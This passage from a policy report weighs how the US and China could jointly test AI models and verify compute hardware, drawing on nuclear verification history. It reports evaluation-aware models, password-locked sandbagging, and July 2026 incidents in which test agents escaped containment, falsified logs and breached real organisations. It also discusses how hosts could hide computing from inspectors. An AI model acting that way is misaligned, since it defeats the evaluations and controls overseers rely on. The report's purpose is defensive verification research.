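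| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |

A difference can be established even when the intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the results directly. One set of 10 runs had 3 successes and the other had 6. If the underlying success rate were the same in both sets, chance alone would split the 9 successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time, so the results do not establish a difference. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 30 and 60 percent, testers would need about 42 runs in each set.

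Showing that a model stays below a low limit takes even more runs. Suppose a treaty banned models that could complete a certain attack more than 5 percent of the time. A model at that limit would fail at the attack ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so ten failures would be weak evidence that a model was below it. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 5 percent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

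Extra runs would not correct the bias from a poor harness or from a model that is holding back.

### What a joint trial could settle

The trials that helped most with arms treaties answered a factual question that was holding up an agreement. Several questions about AI models are factual enough for a joint trial to answer at least in part:

| Question | Could a joint trial settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does this model complete this task under agreed conditions? | Yes, with enough runs |
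| Do two countries' testers get the same result from the same model? | Yes |
| Could someone get more out of the model with better software or more training? | A success would prove that they could, but a failure would not prove that they couldn't |
| Would the model behave the same way outside the test? | In part |
| Does the task represent the danger that worries governments? | In part, but experts would have to judge |
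| Is this level of risk acceptable? | No |

Suppose both sides agree that a model completes a simulated network attack in 30 percent of runs. One government might tolerate this because real networks have people defending them, while the other might want to ban the model because an attacker can try many times. Senators faced the same kind of choice in 1999, when they considered whether to rely on nuclear weapons without testing them.

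The third row is a problem for any limit on capability. Inspectors can confirm that a model is able to do a forbidden task by watching it complete the task. But a government that wants to prove compliance has to show that its model can't do the task, and its evidence is a series of failed attempts, which poor testing can also produce.

### A trial with a shared reference model

The United States and China could begin with a model that neither side needs to protect. A trial that used the lessons of the earlier cases might go as follows:

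1. The two governments write down the question they want to answer and a rough form of the limit it would serve, leaving the number blank.
2. They choose a reference model with published weights. Each side checks a digital fingerprint of the file to make sure that it has the same copy.
3. They agree on the tasks, the harness, the computing budget, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating.
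4. Each side tests the model at home and seals its results. They then open the results together, so that neither can adjust its own to match.
5. If the results differ by more than chance, engineers from both sides look for the cause and repeat the test.
6. Each side gives the other several altered copies of the model, some of which it has trained to hide a harmless ability, such as solving one type of puzzle. The testers have to say which copies are hiding something.
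7. The two sides exchange all the results, including their mistakes, and only then negotiate the number.

If each side did 100 runs in the fourth step and one counted 62 successes and the other 38, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The testers would know that their methods differed and could correct this before either side accused the other of cheating. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating before it measured a Soviet explosion on site.

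The inspectors in the West German and British trials had no hidden weapons to find. The altered copies in the sixth step would give testers a hidden ability to find, so the trial would measure both how often they miss one and how often they accuse an honest host. Researchers have already made models with hidden abilities, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password.

A published model may be much weaker than the ones that worry governments, so a method that works on it could fail on the stronger models. The small chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk had the same limitation. The two sides would eventually have to try the method on a model that one of them keeps secret.

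### Models that change within months

Seventeen months passed between the Soviet proposal for joint nuclear experiments and the explosion at Semipalatinsk. An AI company can release several new models in that time. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while AI may advance considerably during a single negotiation. A trial could therefore produce accurate measurements of a model that is no longer in use.

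An evaluation method can remain useful after the model it was tried on becomes outdated. An AI agreement could let a joint commission, like the one in the 1990 protocol on nuclear testing, replace old tasks and reference models. The commission could not easily change the agreement's limit, because that would be a political decision. A test on a published model also needs no drilling crew or transport aircraft, so the two sides could repeat it every few months.

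### Models that behave differently when tested

Developers have reported that models sometimes recognise an evaluation and comment on it. A model that recognises an evaluation might behave better than in ordinary use. A government or company could also train a model to fail the tests that inspectors are likely to use. Harack notes that a developer who knows the test questions can "teach to the test", and suggests keeping them secret from the developer.

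Secret questions make it harder to prepare a model for a test, but they don't show whether it is performing below its ability. A little extra training on a task has often restored an ability that researchers had suppressed. But inspectors can't retrain a model without access to its weights or the developer's help, and the weights are what a rival government would be least willing to share. Examining a model's internals might also help, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that this can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

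Testing altered copies would at least show how often the available methods work. If testers found nine of ten hidden abilities in the reference model, both governments would have a detection rate to argue about. That rate would be for abilities people had hidden on purpose, and anything a model had learned to hide during ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### Evaluations that reveal secrets

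An evaluation may expose the host's weights and training methods. It may also expose the inspectors' secrets, since a test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Managed access could limit what human visitors see, and software may be able to limit it further. Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, examined a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each could see the agreed result but not anyone else's data.

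The demonstration answers much of this objection for ordinary commercial models. Harack acknowledges that it is a weaker answer for state secrets, because the commercial technology behind such systems was not built to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The participants were also on good terms, like the two allies who rehearsed warhead inspections. Testers who see only an agreed result are less likely to notice an error, which was also a problem with the information barrier.

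The test result can be a secret too. A government that proves its best model can't carry out a certain attack also tells its rival how far behind it is. Early trials can avoid this problem by testing a published model, but it would return in a trial of secret models.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test that was supposed to be contained. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

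An accident like this would be much worse in a trial between rivals. If an agent escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the attack was an accident. A first trial should therefore leave out cyberattacks, or run them on computers that both sides have examined and that have no internet connection. An older published model would also be less likely to escape than a new one.

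Before starting trial evaluations, the two governments would need a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

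### The US–China dialogue

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, they announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty would need a shared definition of what it limits.

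Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to describing a trial. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could lead to a joint test, but it is a much smaller step because neither side has to show that its methods work.

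Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

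Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

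Evaluating a model could not verify a promise that officers will think about its recommendations to attack before approving them. Testers could establish how often the model recommends an attack, but compliance would depend on what people do with the technology and why, as it does in biological defence research.

Neither government has yet given up much for an AI agreement, so the evidence of political will is weak. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still sees the talks as a possible confidence-building measure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

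### The White House accord and the consent of companies

In the United States, private companies own the models that a trial would eventually have to test. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted on the day of signing that the accord raised questions about enforcement.

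The White House set dates for some of these steps at a 3 December meeting with the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will check that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as still nonbinding.

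If the companies meet these deadlines, they will learn what outside scrutiny costs them and which secrets it exposes, as American chemical companies did from their trial inspections. But an auditor paid by an American company is unlikely to reassure China.

A first trial would need only the American and Chinese governments to agree, as long as it used a published model. Britain or Singapore could supply the testers, since both have led joint exercises, although Beijing might not see either as neutral. Tests of unreleased models would also require the companies' cooperation, or laws that compelled it.

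The American president could approve a trial without asking the Senate, but a treaty limiting models would need the Senate's consent. It would therefore make sense to let a few senators who distrust the idea watch the trial and question the testers. Other countries with advanced AI companies would have to join eventually. If the treaty could not take effect until all of them ratified it, each would have a veto, as each of 44 states does under the test ban.

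## What the cases imply for trials of AI hardware verification

A government could submit a harmless model for evaluation and train a more dangerous one elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would have to check the computers as well as the models. Leading models need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of manufacturers. *If you can't trust then verify* compares these chips to fissile material, the scarce ingredient of nuclear weapons.

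Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, how much computing they do and what kind of job they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that depends on all three. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. People could still use existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

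Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the work that a host declares and checking that the host does no undeclared work. Most methods below deal with declared work.

### Locating chips and reading their reports

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, if governments let the inspectors in. They also describe a way to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if a cheater used a faster radio link.

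Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. The main danger is that someone extracts the chip's key, because another device near the server could then answer for the chip after it has moved. The method also can't find unregistered chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding secret data centres.

Some chips can also report what they are running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and the model, called a hash, which changes if any part of either changes. The chip signs the hash, and inspectors compare it with the hash of an approved model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, inspectors must trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, and current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. China would worry that an American chip maker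 could forge reports for American data centres, and the United States would worry that Chinese engineers could tamper with chips in Chinese data centres.

### Recording the traffic

Inspectors could avoid relying on the chips by recording what goes into and out of the data centre. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a design that does this with network taps. A glass splitter copies the light in a fibre-optic cable, and a simple device computes hashes of the traffic. The host keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only the hashes.

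Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the host has to produce the data behind them. If the host has changed a single byte, the hash won't match. The host therefore commits to a record before it knows which part the inspectors will check. The host also gets a copy of everything the device sends out, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

A network tap's record will be wrong if the tap misses traffic or if data gets around it, for example by radio or through the power lines. Taps at the boundary of a data centre also can't record traffic between the chips inside. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that boundary taps would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the site, but expects taps on the much faster internal links to be harder.

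Limiting the speed of connections between chips can hinder training while still allowing inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to the outside. Chips that train a model together normally exchange corrections to its weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights and 2 bytes per correction, that is 200 gigabytes. A link that carries 10 megabytes a second would need over five hours for each step, but could carry text for thousands of users. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, though, so a limit that is safe today may be too loose in a few years.

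### Running the work again

A matching hash proves that the host kept the right data, but not that the declared model produced it. To check that, inspectors need re-execution, which means running the recorded computation again with the original request, the declared model and the same software settings, then comparing the result with the recorded answer.

An honest host can fail this test because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds back to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such additions, and the order often depends on how many requests they process together. A tiny rounding difference can change a word in the answer, and every later word may then change too.

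Cankaya proposes recording the number of requests in each batch, along with details such as the chip type and software version, so that the second run can follow the same order. A commenter on his draft objected that this would force data centres to freeze all their software or keep retesting it, and that companies would move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Researchers have reproduced training exactly on three kinds of Nvidia chip, but only for small models, the largest with 117 million weights.

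### A place to do the checking

Re-execution requires the model's weights and customers' requests, which the host won't send to a rival. Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides guard and oversee. The host would bring in the recorded data, and software approved by both sides would check it against the earlier hashes, rerun the work and release only the verdict. Like the information barrier for warheads, the centre would hide the evidence that would reveal a mistake.

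Cankaya points out that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build a computer that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He would instead put at least three small computers inside the host's data centre, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They would all run the same check, and no result would leave unless they agreed. This fails if all the computers have the same flaw. A device could also be rigged to send a signal by producing results that differ from the others, so the two sides would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

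Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the shared room unnecessary. Such a proof shows that someone did a computation as claimed without revealing the private data. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so three chips could supply 300 checks. Larger models would take longer, and proofs for training are less advanced. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but they say that current rules on training compute depend on self-reporting.

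### What 300 checks can show

Inspectors can rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs instead of all of them. If 1 percent of the jobs break the rules, a randomly chosen job complies with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 random jobs all comply is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors find at least one violation about 95 percent of the time. The number of checks needed is practically the same whether the data centre ran a million jobs or ten billion.

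| Random checks | Chance of finding a violation if 1% of jobs break the rules | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

These figures assume that checks detect every violation in the sample. If they detect only 80 percent, 300 checks have about a 91 percent chance of detecting at least one violation when the violation rate is 1 percent. Sampling is much better at finding large programmes than rare events, and would almost certainly miss a single request for help with a weapon among a million ordinary ones.

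False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose one honest job in 1,000 fails to reproduce because of a technical fault. Inspectors would then get at least one alarm in 26 percent of their 300-job samples, the same rate as if 0.1 percent of the jobs broke the rules. A cheater could therefore pass off violations as technical faults. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, but he does not specify the procedure.

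Above all, the arithmetic depends on complete records. If a host runs its forbidden jobs on chips that no tap covers, the inspectors can check every recorded job and find nothing. They can try to detect such jobs by comparing the total recorded work with the data centre's capacity. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and its records account for 95 percent of their time in a 30-day month. The missing 5 percent is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations. Over two such months, the unrecorded time would be enough to exceed the limit in the draft treaty.

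Power meters could help show whether the chips were busy during the unexplained hours. Inspectors could also fill a computer's memory with random data and ask for parts of it back, which would show that no room was left for a hidden model. Neither method covers data centres that the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya leaves secret data centres out of scope for his design, although he agrees the problem is very important.

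### What engineers have built so far

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware firm Amodo Design, contains some of the most detailed published measurements. It reports tests on a link carrying up to 400 gigabits a second, using a server with 32 processor cores. The fastest hash functions kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with packets of 64 bytes. A specialised network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The newest data centres already use links two to four times as fast as the one tested.

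Longer fingerprints make it less likely that two different packets will match by chance. At the highest possible packet rate, such a match would occur after about nine seconds on average with 64-bit fingerprints, and after over a thousand years with 128-bit ones. The fastest functions in the test depend on a secret key, which the host also needs to recompute the fingerprints. If the host learns the key too early, it might be able to forge a match. The one function tested that is designed to be secure without a key kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

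Researchers have also tested re-execution. Cankaya reports that he exactly reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-weight model, with software that copies the order of the original additions. He calls the program a proof of concept and has not optimised it for speed. Other researchers compare results statistically and tolerate small rounding differences. In one test, they needed only two tokens of output and a compact record of the model's internal calculations to tell, almost every time, when someone had substituted a cruder, compressed version of the model.

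Two larger pilots are under way but have no published results. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one that combines taps and re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, the startup Lucid Computing is installing equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute will attack the system using a plan that Lucid doesn't see beforehand, and the results will be public even if they are bad. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. Even if the pilot meets that target, an error of that size could hide the missing 5 percent in the example above. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

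Other parts are still only proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a tap that doesn't require either side to trust the other's processor, and estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Nobody has built the neutral data centre, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a memory test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

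No trial of AI hardware verification between rival states is publicly known. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as an example of rivals cooperating on verification, and Amodo Design names it as an inspiration. The existing pilots are closer to the private seismic project of 1986, although that project involved scientists from both rival countries.

### Designing an AI counterpart to the 1988 experiment

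The two governments should agree on a reference measurement before the trial, as Washington and Moscow did in 1988. AI engineers can choose a less disputed one, because they can calculate the size of a known job. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, which 16 chips could finish in roughly five hours. If one side's meters showed 1.5 × 10^20, both sides would know the meters were reading 25 percent high. The calibration might not last, because a new chip or program can change the relation between power and computing much faster than the rock changes at a nuclear test site, and a cheater can design a job to look like another one.

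The side with doubts should bring its own equipment. Both countries did so in 1988, whereas the Americans measured alone in 1958. For AI, each side could attach its own hashing device to the same split beam of light. But unlike the measuring cable, which the explosion destroyed, these devices would stay near the host's secrets for years. Searching a duplicate set of equipment, as the 1990 protocol allowed, may not be enough for modern chips, since researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip in ways nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

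Outside evidence is also weaker for computations than for nuclear tests. Seismic stations in other countries recorded the 1988 explosions, so the visitors could check their on-site measurements against those recordings. Computations produce no comparable signal, so if a host defeats the devices in its data centre, the other side has to rely on spies, whistleblowers and satellite pictures of buildings and power lines.

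Trials should begin with a rehearsal on a published model, in which one team hides forbidden computing jobs and another tries to find them. They should then move to a data centre with real customers and secrets, because Britain developed random selective access by practising at its own defence sites.

Even a slow leak from such a site can matter. A hidden channel of 1 kilobit a second would need over 250 years to copy a model with a trillion weights (about a terabyte at one byte per weight). But it could carry about 20 words a second, enough to smuggle out a secret model's answers, and would leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, unlike a British inspector who glimpsed a covered weapon part but could not take the weapon home.

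Chip makers and cloud companies should take part from the beginning, as chemical companies did in the 1980s but American drug companies did not in the 1990s. The governments owned the test sites they opened in 1988, but private companies own most American AI chips and process other people's data on them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 United Nations brief, argues that a system would need the agreement of fewer players because the industry is concentrated. But each of those players is also harder to replace, and the chemical companies had the extra incentive of protecting their exports. Cost will also matter, and Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth.

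The trial also needs a draft text, which START's negotiators had and the warhead dismantlement experts lacked. The text could start with a narrow promise, such as using a named cluster only for inference. Scher and colleagues have written a much more ambitious draft, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

A limit on computing would also become less effective over time, unlike a limit on yield. A 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974, but algorithms improve, so the same 10^24 operations produce a more capable model every year. The draft therefore allows governments to change the limits and restricts some AI research. Taps can't verify a ban on research, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

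### Starting now or waiting

Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* says that nuclear agreements happened largely because of verification technology. That overstates its role, but negotiators can only use methods that already exist when politics makes a treaty possible. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort. A few years is a long time in AI, and the task may get harder as companies learn to spread training over many smaller sites. According to Amodo Design, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

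The case for delaying a joint trial is that the methods have barely been tested against attacks. Lucid Computing cites a review by Amodo Design, which found that nobody had started testing re-execution systems by attacking them. If the first joint trial produced many false alarms, officials who oppose an agreement could cite them for years. A trial could also fix an arbitrary standard of accuracy, as Lamb feared CORRTEX would. Each side would also learn about the other's defences, then practise attacks in secret on copies of the equipment.

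Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power in whoever controls it. A device that can switch off chips as well as monitor them would be especially dangerous, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Most of these objections apply much more strongly to a working data centre than to a test cluster. Two racks of older chips in a third country, running a published model, would expose few secrets, and both sides could supply people to try to defeat the verification system. Such a trial could begin without a treaty, while negotiators drafted the commitment to be verified. Moving to a data centre with real secrets would require a decision like Gorbachev's to open Semipalatinsk, which neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to make.
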